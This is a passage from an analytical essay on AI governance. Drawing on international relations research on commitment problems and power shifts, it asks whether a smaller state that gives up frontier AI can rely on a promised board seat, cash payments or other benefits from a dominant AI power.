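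The clearest case of an equal vote losing its value is how the US and the European Union used their market power at the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. Steinberg (1995) describes the manoeuvre in *Transatlantic Cooperation In Managing The World Trading System*. Members of the old GATT owed one another "most-favoured-nation" treatment, meaning tariffs as low as those they gave their best-treated partner. The US and the European Union withdrew from the old GATT and joined the WTO, which had its own new GATT. That ended their obligations to any country that stayed behind. No member could afford to lose both markets, and to regain the same access a country had to join the WTO and accept all the agreements that came with it, including rules on intellectual property.

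No country had lost its vote, and a developing country could refuse the new agreements and keep its full rights in the old GATT, but the two largest markets had left it. Gruber's mechanism operated here within an existing organisation, and entrenchment did not protect against it. The leading state in Arvenia's case could do the same by founding a second AI board and offering its newest models only to those who joined.

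But the powerful members did not get their way quickly or easily. The US government identified the issues in 1980, the round began in 1986, and it ended in 1994, with some important provisions not due to take effect until after 2000. The manoeuvre also took two powers acting together, so weaker states have more room to bargain when the strongest members are rivals. Steinberg describes how often each power was tempted to make a separate deal. In a dispute over cars, for example, the Europeans infuriated the US government by reaching their own arrangement with Japan.

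The strongest states can override a consensus rule, but Steinberg argues that they keep it because it is useful to them. A government that must win everyone's consent learns what everyone wants, and powerful states can use that information to draft a package that will pass. The rule also preserves the appearance of equality, an arrangement Steinberg calls "organized hypocrisy". Weaker states also benefit, because a package has to contain enough to keep them from walking away.

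By 2022 the American share of WTO members' output had fallen to about a quarter, and Steinberg judged the organization incapable of making new rules. But bilateral and regional trade agreements were spreading, which limited the value of blocking a decision at the WTO, since the other members could still make it elsewhere.

### Few votes and informal control

A leading state may not need to leave an institution to get its way. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argued that international organisations run on two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. In ordinary times members follow the formal rules, and the leading state accepts decisions it would not have chosen. When it has an urgent interest in a particular case, it uses informal means. It may have better access to the organisation's managers, see proposals earlier, or settle the matter before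 the board meets.

In Stone's theory, the leading state accepts fewer formal votes than its power would justify in exchange for being able to intervene informally when it badly wants to. The other states tolerate these interventions because they are exceptional and because the organisation is worth more with the leading state in it. If the interventions became routine, the other states would stop relying on the organisation, and the leading state would lose something it finds useful.

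Stone's main case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. In earlier work, he found that when borrowers broke these conditions, the IMF suspended their loans for less time if they had powerful patrons. The formal rules were the same for everyone, but the IMF enforced them less strictly for borrowers with such patrons.

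This is less bleak than Mearsheimer's view, since the formal rules still settle most decisions. But it means a good record can mislead Arvenia. The leading state might respect the board's votes on the model specification for years, including votes it loses, and still, when it really wants to, get around the clause that bars its models from breaking into other governments' networks. The theory also gives reason to doubt offers that look generous. Forethought's proposal, with its American majority, at least makes clear who controls most decisions. A leading state that asks for only 20% of the votes may be giving up real control, or it may expect to get its way without needing the votes.

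### How quickly votes follow power

Formal voting shares change as countries rise and fall, but much faster in some organisations than in others. Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, argues that the difference depends on competition. If members can easily get the same service elsewhere, a dissatisfied member can threaten to do so, and the organisation has to give it a larger share of the votes. If there is no good substitute, the threat is weak and the old distribution of votes survives.

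Lipscy tests this by comparing the IMF with the World Bank, which finances development. The two are easy to compare because they began at the same conference, have nearly the same members, and use very similar voting rules, but they do different work. Governments, regional banks and private organisations can all finance development, so a country unhappy with the World Bank has many other ways to spend its money. Financial crises are better handled by a single body with almost universal membership, because that body has to monitor every country's finances, find very large sums at short notice, and take the blame for conditions that would be politically difficult for another government to impose.

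The theory predicts that votes at the World Bank will follow economic power more closely than votes at the IMF, and Lipscy found that they do. Although the two bodies share members and rules, bargaining over shares produced very different results, and the IMF was slower to adjust. Japan, for example, became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder several years before it reached second place in the IMF. Two organisations are a small sample, and some other difference between them could explain the gap. But the most obvious alternatives, membership and voting rules, cannot account for much of it.

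A state's seat can outlast the power that justified it if members would find the organisation hard to replace. For a weaker state, this is the most encouraging result in the literature on how institutions follow power. The protection has a limit, which appears in Kaya's work on formal and informal power in the IMF, the World Bank and the G20 group of large economies. Established powers may be slow to give up their formal privileges, and rising powers may respond by moving the bargaining to a new forum. A state can then keep its share of the votes in the old body while fewer decisions are made there.

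A board for model specifications might be fairly easy to replace, because the leading state already has the people who write and apply the rules and could set up a second board within weeks. A body that inspected data centres in many countries would be harder to replace, because inspectors need permission to enter. By Lipscy's reasoning, a seat on the inspection body should therefore be more durable than a seat on the board.

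### Does a sole superpower need a good reputation?

In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth examined the main theories about what restrains a dominant state and concluded that, for American security policy after the Cold War, each of the supposed restraints was weak. On institutions, they argue that a state has many reputations. Other governments judge the US separately on trade, arms control and defending its allies, so a broken promise in one field may do little harm to its reputation in the others. This challenges the view of many institutionalists that a government which breaks its word in one institution will lose trust in all of them, and that even a very powerful state therefore has reason to keep small promises.

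If they are right, the leading state could ignore Arvenia's vote on AI and remain a trusted trading partner. Keohane's point about linked issues is a partial answer, since a treaty can deliberately link AI to trade. But the other members would have to be willing to use that link. A government that depends on the leading state's models for its hospitals may decide that Arvenia's vote isn't worth a trade dispute.

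A better reply is that a state can be far ahead in every measure of strength and still fail to get what it wants from others. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) argues that material capabilities are only one source of power, and power only one source of influence. On its account, influence varies with the situation and depends on social relations as much as on resources. Together with Thompson's point about information, this suggests that Brooks and Wohlforth underestimate what a dominant state loses when it acts alone. A damaged reputation may hurt it less than going without the many things that only willing partners will do.

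This reply is strong when the leading state wants to rebuild a country or enforce export controls, because both require the cooperation of many officials abroad. It is weaker when the leading state wants to change a line in a model specification, which its own engineers can do. Institutions may also survive without the leading state. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes global governance as showing both defection by major powers and "persistent resilience", and expects any restored or new order to come from middle powers, regional bodies, and networks of officials, companies and campaigners. Such an order would help the remaining states cooperate, but it would not give them a say over a leading state that had left.

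### What a vote is worth

In all of these arguments, a vote is worth what the leading state would lose by acting without it. In the Security Council, that loss is the added difficulty of using force without approval. In Gruber's cases it is whatever the missing partner would have contributed, and for Lipscy it is the difficulty of replacing the organisation. Brooks and Wohlforth in effect claim that this loss is usually small for a sole superpower.

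Keohane and Martin could accept this too, but they disagree with realists about how much of the loss comes from the institution itself. If a board provides information that states can't get elsewhere, links AI to trade, or gives decisions legitimacy that brings in help, a state that bypasses a vote loses more than the members' power alone would make it lose. Otherwise, the vote adds little to the leverage its holder already had.

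Suppose the leading state values removing the clause on network intrusion at 10. If it went around the board to remove it, it would lose chip imports worth 8 and other states' cooperation worth 4. That total of 12 is more than 10, so the clause stands and Arvenia's seat looks secure. Then the leading state builds its own chip factories, and the loss from chip imports falls to 1. The board's rules haven't changed, but the leading state would now lose only 5 by going around it. The board's members can therefore demand a concession worth at most 5 in exchange for their votes, and Arvenia will have to share it with any other member whose vote the leading state needs.

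## Does a promised voice lose its value exactly when it is needed?

Once the leading state can make its own chips, going around the board costs it 5 instead of 12, and the clause that protects Arvenia's networks is no longer safe. Both governments could have foreseen this when Arvenia signed, and the leading state may sincerely have wanted to promise never to take advantage. Much of what political scientists know about the value of such a promise comes from studying war, because doubt that a promise will be kept can make governments fight over things they could have divided.

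### Sincere promises that nobody can rely on

War is expensive, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that rational governments may still fail to reach one because they have secret information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, because no higher authority can hold them to the settlement.

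In Fearon's model of preventive war, states A and B divide something valuable in every period. A proposes the division, and B either accepts or fights. A is about to become stronger and will then demand the most that B would give up without fighting. The most A can offer B in compensation is everything in the first period. If B's coming loss of strength is large compared with its cost of fighting, even that is too little, and B attacks before its chances of winning fall.

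Fearon writes that the declining state, B in this model, "fears the peace it will have to accept" rather than a later attack by A. Neither state misunderstands the other. Before the First World War, for example, Russia might have liked to reassure Austria-Hungary by promising restraint in the Balkans. But once the Russian army had grown, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a bolder Russian policy, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, though it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

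Arvenia can therefore believe everything the leading state's diplomats tell it and still doubt that its seat will continue to give it a voice. A later government may not find it worthwhile to listen to Arvenia, in a situation that today's diplomats can't control.

### Powell's condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version with two players. Player 1 is about to become stronger, and player 2 still has the leverage to demand something in return. Each period brings a benefit worth 1 for them to share. They can agree on today's shares but cannot bind themselves to future ones. Either player can also use some form of power to lock in a payoff, which destroys part of the total. Bargaining is certain to break down when

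δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that both players give the next period compared with the present one. *B* is the present value of everything they will ever have to share, which is 1/(1 − δ). *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are what players 1 and 2 can each guarantee themselves from period *t* onwards, whatever the other does, and *M*₁(*t* + 1) is what player 1 can guarantee itself from the next period onwards. The left side measures how much power is about to shift towards player 1. The right side is the surplus from agreement, which is what remains of the total after each player has received what it could secure alone. The players cannot avoid a breakdown if power will shift by more than this surplus in a single period.

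The condition follows from the limit on what player 1 can credibly offer. It can give player 2 all of the present period's benefit, worth 1. Once player 1 is strong, it will never accept less than *M*₁(*t* + 1), so it cannot credibly promise more than *B* − *M*₁(*t* + 1) of the future benefit. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t* + 1)]. If player 2 can lock in more than that, it will refuse the offer, and rearranging the inequality gives Powell's condition.

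Suppose the leading state is player 1 and Arvenia is player 2. Arvenia could lock something in without war by refusing to sign and keeping its laboratory. Let δ be 0.9, which makes *B* equal to 10, and let each state be able to secure 4 today, which leaves a surplus of 2. If the leading state will be able to secure 5 next year, the left side is only 0.5 and a deal is possible. If it will be able to secure 8, the left side is 3.2 and no deal will hold, because the leading state's best credible offer falls from 5.5 to 2.8, less than the 4 Arvenia can get by refusing.

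A seat on the board is part of what that offer promises for the future. Arvenia should value the seat at no more than what the leading state would still concede after becoming stronger, even if the treaty firmly entrenches it.

Powell discusses a study by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo that describes a situation close to that of an entrenched seat. When a political party that rarely wins elections takes office, it may surround its policies with rigid procedures so that the usual winners can't easily repeal them, even though this has drawbacks for the party itself. Arvenia would do much the same by demanding a seat that nobody could remove without its consent. But the party can rely on courts to enforce the procedures against its successors, whereas Arvenia would need a court that the leading state still had reason to obey.

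### Giving up a source of bargaining power

In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently considered necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

Frontier AI resembles those islands, because a state that gives it up also gives up some of its ability to resist the next demand. Closing the laboratory widens the later gap between Arvenia and the leading state. Arvenia also can no longer threaten to become a competitor, which was one reason for the leading state not to ignore its vote. A single small laboratory may not matter much to the leading state, but if twenty countries sign similar agreements, together they may remove the competition that would have restrained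 it, even though each country's contribution is minor.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this kind of bargain. Two states repeatedly divide territory, and each division determines their odds of winning a war in the next period. Fearon found that the state losing ground never fights at the first demand, even though it knows that others will follow, as long as small transfers of territory cause only small changes in the odds. The stronger state always asks for just little enough that the other prefers conceding to fighting.

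The long-run outcome depends on how much territory affects the odds. If the effect is weak, the concessions lead to a stable division. If it is strong, the state that began with less loses nearly everything, or disappears, without a war. Arvenia could follow a similar path by accepting a narrower remit for the board one year and a lower majority for changing the specification a few years later. It might be right each time that refusing would be worse and still end up with no influence, even though the leading state never broke the treaty.

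A weaker state may prefer to fight rather than concede if a small concession can cause a sudden jump in power. Giving up a mountain pass can do this in a territorial dispute, and closing the last laboratory able to catch up might do it in AI. Powell points out that the jump has to be fairly large to lead to war if fighting does lasting damage. If fighting would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, for instance, the stronger side's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

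### When the leading state honours a vote

The comparison that decided what happened to the network intrusion clause can serve as a general rule. If *G* is what the leading state would gain by bypassing the vote and *C* is what it would lose, a state that cares only about these consequences honours the vote when *C* ≥ *G*.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, derive the same kind of condition for a much larger promise. They ask how the US could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their model, a state that wants to dominate gains *V*_D by breaking its pledge but incurs a penalty *m* that it attached to the pledge beforehand. It keeps its word only if *V*_D ≤ *m*. A state that doesn't want to dominate keeps its word anyway, but other countries can't easily tell the two apart.

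A decisive AI advantage can increase what the leading state gains from a bypass and reduce what it loses. Before the advantage, removing the clause that stops the models from breaking into other governments' networks was worth 10 to the leading state, but it would have lost 12 through a bypass. With the advantage, the loss might fall to 2, because other countries can no longer withhold much that the leading state needs. The gain might also rise to 50, because better models could turn access to those networks into lasting control of the governments that use them. Either change alone would make the clause unsafe.

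*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, says that a decisive advantage by definition leaves other countries unable to meaningfully constrain the leader. Patell and Guest add that penalties agreed today may matter less as AI makes the leading state richer, which they call the "power shift problem". A fine that would be painful now might be trivial to an economy many times larger.

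The gain from a bypass is less certain to rise. Many votes concern matters the leading state hardly cares about, and great wealth may make it easier for that state to be generous about them. Arvenia could therefore keep winning minor votes under a dominant leader while losing the few that would have protected it.

### What the seat is worth

Suppose Arvenia puts the probability that the leading state will achieve dominance at 0.3. A seat that the leading state honours is worth 20 to Arvenia without dominance and 200 with it, because in a world with a dominant state Arvenia has much more to lose. The leading state honours the seat with probability 0.9 if it is not dominant and 0.1 if it is. All these numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see how the risks combine. The seat's expected value is

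(0.7 × 0.9 × 20) + (0.3 × 0.1 × 200) = 12.6 + 6 = 18.6

Averaged over both cases, the leading state honours the seat with probability 0.66. If that were the probability in each case, the seat would be worth 48.8. Arvenia loses 30.2 of that because the leading state is least likely to honour the seat when doing so would matter most.

In finance this is called wrong-way risk. A bank might insure its mortgages with a firm that has itself bet heavily on housing. If house prices collapse, the bank is owed the most just when the insurer goes bankrupt. A weaker state that was promised a seat is in the same position as the bank, except that the leading state fails to honour its promise because it has become so strong, whereas the insurer has become too weak to pay.

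The 30.2 is the size of the negative covariance between the seat's value and whether the leading state honours the seat. With two cases, it equals 0.3 × 0.7 × (200 − 20) × (0.9 − 0.1). It is zero if the seat is worth the same with or without dominance, or if the leading state is equally reliable in both cases.

The seat also gives Arvenia almost no extra protection as the danger grows. Its expected value rises only from 18 if there is no chance of dominance to 20 if dominance is certain. The expected value of a fully reliable seat would have risen from 20 to 200.

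The result is sensitive to the 0.1, which is also the hardest number to estimate.

| Probability that a dominant leader honours the seat | Expected value of the seat | Value with the same average reliability in both cases | Loss from wrong-way risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| 0.1 | 18.6 | 48.8 | 30.2 |
| 0.3 | 30.6 | 53.3 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 42.6 | 57.7 | 15.1 |
| 0.9 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 0 |

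Each increase of 0.1 in this probability adds 6 to the value of the seat. Raising the leading state's reliability without dominance from 0.9 to a perfect 1 would add only 1.4. If closing the laboratory costs Arvenia 30, it should sign only if it thinks a dominant leader would honour the seat with a probability of at least 0.29. Arvenia should therefore spend its effort in the negotiations on what would still restrain a dominant leader, even if this means accepting a somewhat less reliable seat in ordinary times. (Money that Arvenia has already received would not depend on this later decision, though it carries other risks.)

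### Justen's warning about the usual tools

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen lists ordinary ways for the US to make its promises more believable. It can build a record of keeping smaller commitments, accept inspections, put its promises into ratified treaties, and agree beforehand on penalties for breaking them. A promise needs more of this support when the benefit is hard to verify or easy to withdraw. A government knows when it has received cash, but may find it hard to tell whether it is receiving something less tangible, such as military protection. A promised seat on the board needs a lot of support on both counts, because Arvenia may not know which decisions bypass the board, and the leading state can stop listening at any time.

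Justen warns that these tools may stop working late in AI development. The leading state might have new weapons of mass destruction, enormous wealth, or technology that protects it from nuclear attack, and could then abandon nearly all its existing commitments with few consequences for itself. Justen describes the problem as formidable and leaves it unsolved.

The seat example suggests why the warning is so serious for a weaker state. Most of the usual tools raise the 0.9, but a tool that works only while the leading state needs other countries does little for the 0.1, where most of the seat's potential value is. There are several replies to this warning, some stronger than others.

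### Repeated dealings and reputation

Keohane's argument from repeated dealings gives the leading state a reason to honour the seat while it still needs partners, but not once it is dominant. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting many future meetings protects neither of them, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate.

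Powell gives a more general reason. In the standard theory of repeated games, patient players can always sustain cooperation, but they play the same game in every round. Nobody's power changes, so Powell's condition can never hold. In the earlier numerical example, if the leading state could secure 4 both this year and next, the left side of the condition would be −0.4, which is below any possible surplus. The theory's conclusion about patient players therefore depends on power staying constant, which may not be true in an AI race.

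Patell and Guest note that reputation has a similar weakness, because a dominant state may leave others few opportunities to punish a broken promise. American voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, especially if the US appeared to benefit. Patell and Guest think a dominant state would still have some reason to keep its promises, because its government might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling it as a tyrant. But they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

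A long record of good behaviour may also be less informative than it looks. A leading state that plans to ignore Arvenia once it is dominant has strong reason to honour Arvenia's votes until then. Patell and Guest show this formally for sacrifices that don't depend on what a state does later. An aggressive state will make them too, because it has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping others calm while it builds its advantage. Even if the record reveals the intentions of today's leaders, it may be a poor guide to those of their successors, and people's aims can change when they suddenly gain much more power.

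### Domestic law

Domestic law may be more promising because its force does not come from other states. Suppose the leading state passes a law requiring its agencies to use only models whose specification the board has approved. Officials who bypassed the board could then have to answer to their own courts and legislature. Those institutions do not weaken merely because Arvenia does, so the law could raise the 0.1 in a way that trade sanctions could not.

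Patell and Guest examine several versions of this idea for the US. The government could make the process for changing a model specification public and require audits whenever anyone removes a guarantee. Congress could insist on being consulted before the president uses force against another state. These measures would make a promise harder to break, and breaking it more embarrassing at home.

The existing law on the use of force is not an encouraging precedent, though. When a president sends forces into hostilities without authorisation, the War Powers Resolution generally requires a report within 48 hours and an end to the fighting within 60 days. In 2011 the executive branch argued that American air operations in Libya were not hostilities, so the 60-day limit did not apply. Bills to revise or replace the resolution in 2014, 2021 and 2023 did not become law. The 2014 bill covered combat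 operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a week. Exceptions in the rules on covert action could also keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

A law about model specifications would have similar gaps. If it covered "the national model", an agency could avoid it by calling its own system something else. The legislature, where Arvenia has no votes, could also repeal the law when it became inconvenient. Domestic law is still one of the better replies, especially in a country where courts regularly rule against the government. Its value depends on whether people inside the leading state would want to enforce a foreign country's vote against their own government's wishes.

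### Uncertainty over who will lead

States that don't know which of them will win can share power as insurance against losing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* includes a scenario in which the US and China insure themselves by agreeing to share at least some future resources.

But uncertainty does more to explain why they sign than why they would keep their word. Once a state knows it has won, it no longer needs insurance, and it is the one that has to make the concessions. Forethought's scenario relies on other means of enforcement, including third parties and AI tools that let a state bind itself to the deal. The scenario also involves two states that could each win, whereas Arvenia is not a serious contender, so the leading state does not need insurance against being ruled by it.

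A different kind of uncertainty could help Arvenia after it has signed, if the leading state isn't sure its lead is decisive. Suppose bypassing a vote would bring the leading state a gain of 50, but also a loss of 5 if its lead is decisive or 200 if it is not. It should then honour the vote unless it is more than about 77% confident that its lead is decisive. A cautious government might honour votes for years because a mistake would be so damaging. This protection disappears once the lead is clear, and the leading state may know that before anyone else does. Other countries can estimate the capacity of its data centres from satellite images, but finding out from a distance what the models inside can do is much harder.

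Patell and Guest note that a foreign government may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the US is about to get one, or that the US would want to abuse it. Each doubt reduces the reassurance it needs. If it also expects the advantage to be temporary, the US promise only has to last until the balance of power changes. This makes agreements easier to reach, but it doesn't make a seat more reliable if the doubts turn out to be wrong.

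### If power shifts slowly

Powell's condition concerns the shift in a single period, so a slower shift may not trigger it. In the numerical example, a rise from 4 to 8 in one year ruled out a deal. Suppose instead that the amount the leading state can secure rises by 1 a year for four years, while the amount Arvenia can secure falls from 4 to 0. The surplus stays at 2, and the left side of the condition never exceeds 0.5. A deal is therefore possible every year, but by the end the leading state can secure 8 of the 10 by itself and Arvenia can secure nothing. A gradual shift helps avoid a breakdown but does little to preserve Arvenia's influence.

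The main benefit of a promised voice is time to respond. Justen suggests agreements made up of small, reversible steps. China, for instance, would halt a frontier programme without dismantling it, and could restart if the US broke its word. If Arvenia did the same, it could respond to being ignored by restarting its own programme. How well this protects Arvenia depends on how far the leading state can advance before the restart is complete, which could be three years if Arvenia has to reopen a laboratory. Powell notes that differences in economic growth have probably been too small to cause war through such shifts in power, although it is hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. That is some comfort if AI changes the balance of power at the pace of past industrial growth, but very little if the change is much faster.

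Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, raises a deeper objection to the whole argument, which is that if everyone can see a dangerous shift coming, the rising state can offer to limit its own future power. When Chadefaux adds this option to a standard two-period model in which a large shift would otherwise cause war, war never occurs, however large or rapid the shift would have been. States do bargain this way, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when the US agreed to limit a fleet that was on course to overtake Britain's. The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

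Chadefaux also explains that this solution can fail when a capability, such as knowledge or a first nuclear weapon, is hard to transfer or divide. Limits are also harder to agree on when a state's power and wealth come from the same source. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours, and bargaining can then break down if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. Frontier AI presents both difficulties. Much of it is knowledge, and a model that does useful office work may also be able to break into a foreign ministry's computers.

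Even so, Chadefaux's argument suggests that Arvenia's bargain has the concessions the wrong way round. Arvenia, the declining state, gives up a source of power, while the rising leading state gives up a seat on the board. That seat could correct some of this if the board controlled how fast the leading state trained new models or how much computing power it could use, because Arvenia's vote would then affect the size of the later gap in power. A vote on the model specification alone would not limit that gap.

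## Is money already paid safer than a seat?

Arvenia could ask for money instead of a vote. If the leading state pays before Arvenia closes its laboratory, it has kept that part of the bargain, even if a later government doesn't care what Arvenia thinks. But the leading state could still freeze the money, refuse to sell what Arvenia most wants to buy, or grow so rich that the money is worth little by comparison.

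### How easily the giver can take a benefit back

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen considers how easy a benefit is to verify and how easy it is to withdraw. These two properties give a rough ranking of everything the leading state might offer Arvenia. The table lists the benefits in order, starting with the hardest to take back.

| Benefit | Can Arvenia tell that it has it? | How could the leading state take it back? |
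|---|---|---|
| Paid-out money, spent or kept at home | Yes | Only by force or threats |
| Money and other assets held abroad | Yes | By ordering whoever holds them to freeze them |
| Shares in AI companies | Yes, though their future value is uncertain | By forcing a sale, imposing special taxes or removing voting rights |
| Instalments | Only as each one arrives | By not making the next payment |
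| Remote access to models | Mostly, though it might not notice a weaker or slower model | By switching it off |
| A vote | Often not | By ignoring it or deciding elsewhere |

A vote comes last because the leading state can ignore it as easily as it can switch off a model, and much less visibly.

The form of a benefit can affect how safe it is. A copy of a model's weights on Arvenia's own computers would be almost as hard to take back as cash, although the model would soon be out of date. Instalments would be safer if the leading state paid them all in advance into an escrow account, where a neutral third party held the money until it was due. Justen suggests a more speculative version, in which both sides deposit something valuable and a side that breaks the agreement loses its deposit, possibly to the other side. Either version works only if the third party can resist pressure from the leading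 state.

The leading state has reason to prefer the bottom of the list. If it paid everything in advance, Arvenia could keep the money and reopen its laboratory, so the commitment problem would then be Arvenia's. Instalments and remote access let the leading state stop giving if Arvenia cheats, but they also let it stop when Arvenia has done nothing wrong.

### Comparing 40 in cash with the seat

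The seat in the earlier example was worth 18.6 to Arvenia, because a dominant leading state would probably ignore it. Suppose the leading state offers 40 in cash instead, and pays before the laboratory closes. The money keeps its full value if the leading state never becomes dominant and half its value if it does. With the same 0.3 probability of dominance, it is worth

(0.7 × 40) + (0.3 × 20) = 28 + 6 = 34

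That is more than the 30 Arvenia would lose by closing the laboratory, so the cash alone would justify signing, but the seat alone would not. The seat would be worth as much as the cash if the probability that a dominant leading state would honour it were about 0.36 instead of 0.1.

The cash is worth more than the seat partly because it is safer and partly because the offer is large. A benefit's safety can be measured as the share it keeps of what it would be worth if nothing went wrong. The cash keeps 85% (34 of 40), while the seat keeps about 25% (18.6 of 74). The cash is therefore much safer, but the seat would still be worth more if the leading state offered less than about 22.

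The last column of the next table shows how likely a dominant leading state must be to honour the seat for the seat to be worth as much as the cash. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Value of cash | Value of seat | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 34 | 18.6 | 36% |
| Cash becomes worthless under dominance | 28 | 18.6 | 26% |
| Cash keeps its full value under dominance | 40 | 18.6 | 46% |
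| Probability of dominance is 0.1 | 38 | 18.2 | Over 100%, so the seat can't catch up |
| Probability of dominance is 0.5 | 30 | 19 | 21% |
| Cash offer is only 20 | 17 | 18.6 | 7% |
| An honoured seat is worth 1,000 under dominance | 34 | 42.6 | 7% |

Even if the cash would become worthless once a state became dominant, it is still worth more than the seat overall, because most of its value comes from the more likely case in which no state becomes dominant. The seat compares best with the cash when the stakes are very high. If a dominant state might end Arvenia's independence, a 10% chance of a working veto could be worth more than any realistic payment. But Arvenia would then rely heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well. In the last row, lowering that probability from 10% to 5% reduces the seat's value from 42.6 to 27.6, which is less than the cash.

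### Frozen reserves

Nobody disputed that Russia's central bank owned its foreign reserves when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The European Union and the G7 countries then froze about €260 billion of them, roughly half the total. About €210 billion of this was in the EU, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. Russia could still use its other reserves, including the gold in its own vaults.

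At first the EU had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so any member government could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU added a separate ban on transferring the assets, which keeps them frozen even if the ordinary sanctions lapse (Mayer Brown, 2025). Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025), the ban is temporary and reversible, but it should end only when Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations to Ukraine, and ceased to pose a serious risk to Europe's economy. In *Article 122 TFEU*, Kreilinger (2025) calls the measure a "legal workaround" and notes that the freeze may last indefinitely.

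The EU has been more cautious about spending the assets than about freezing them. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put the sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet at €202 billion. By then Euroclear had paid the EU about €6.6 billion of the profits from these assets, and the EU has used such proceeds to support Ukraine. But EU leaders chose to fund a €90 billion loan to Ukraine by borrowing on the markets instead of backing a loan with the assets, according to Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026). The idea of using the assets came back in August 2026, Euronews reported in *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets* (2026). In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine ruled out including them in the talks on the next long-term budget, Shandra (2026) reported in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen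 assets will stay off the table*.

Russia has not freed the money through the courts. A Moscow court ruled for the central bank in May 2026 and rejected Euroclear's appeal in July, but Euroclear does not accept the court's jurisdiction, and the claim is not recognised under EU law. The central bank has also asked an EU court to annul the new ban. Twelve member states have joined that case on the Council's side, according to *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) by RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. The bank argues, among other things, that the Council adopted the ban by majority vote when EU law required unanimity. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) also argues that the Council exceeded its powers, because the measure is foreign policy presented as economic policy.

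Russia has therefore legally owned the assets for nearly five years without being able to use them. An EU government that opposed the freeze could previously end it by refusing to renew the sanctions, but the decision to extend the freeze by majority vote took away that veto.

The danger to Arvenia would normally be smaller, since it would not have invaded anyone. But a government can lose its reserves for other reasons. The US froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's after the Taliban took power in 2021. Arvenia would be most at risk, and would most need the money, in a serious quarrel with the leading state, for example if that state ignored the agreement and Arvenia responded by reopening its laboratory.

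Suppose Arvenia leaves all 40 in the leading state's banks, and a dominant leading state would freeze the whole amount with a probability of 0.9. The cash is then worth 28.6, still much more than the seat is worth. Arvenia could reduce the risk further by paying off foreign debts, building power stations, or keeping gold at home. But gold earns no interest, and a government can't sell a power station quickly in an emergency.

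### If the leading state becomes much richer

Arvenia's money could also lose much of its importance while remaining safely in its own hands. Suppose Arvenia invests the payment in a fund worth 4% of the leading state's annual output. If that state's economy then grows tenfold because of AI while the fund grows by half, the fund will be worth only 0.6% of its output. (Whether AI could produce growth on that scale is a separate question.)

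How much this matters depends on what Arvenia wants to buy. The fund might pay for as many doctors as before, and for more medicines if AI makes them cheaper. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that in an extreme boom even a tiny share of the gains could satisfy most material needs. But some preferences are positional, meaning they depend on how much one has compared with others. Military security is largely positional, because defences that could stop last decade's weapons may be useless against this decade's. The assumption that Arvenia's money keeps half its value under dominance is therefore an average. Money for health care might keep nearly all its value, and money for defence almost none.

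A payment tied to AI profits, like the profit index on Justen's list of offers, would help with this problem. But if the leading state has to pay it every year, Arvenia has traded money up front for instalments, which will be largest when the leading state has least reason to pay them.

### If the leading state refuses to sell

Arvenia's money is also less useful if the leading state won't sell its best models, or the chips needed to train and run competing ones. Bostrom expects the government hosting the leading AI companies may restrict their sales abroad, because the same systems could help plan military operations or break into computer networks. It might even keep the most capable systems from its own citizens. The American restriction on foreign use of two Anthropic models in June 2026 applied even to foreigners who could pay.

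A refusal to sell is a narrower threat than a freeze. Arvenia could still buy food, machinery and older software with its 40, and its finance ministry might see nothing wrong. But if Arvenia had planned to spend 15 of the 40 on defending its networks against frontier AI, it might find nobody willing to sell it a good enough defence at any price.

Arvenia would do better to buy what it needs early, while the leading state still allows sales. Training engineers and securing government networks would be fairly uncontroversial. Stockpiling advanced chips would be more useful but much harder to explain, because it would look like preparation to reopen the laboratory. A serious agreement would probably forbid it.

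### Owning part of the AI companies

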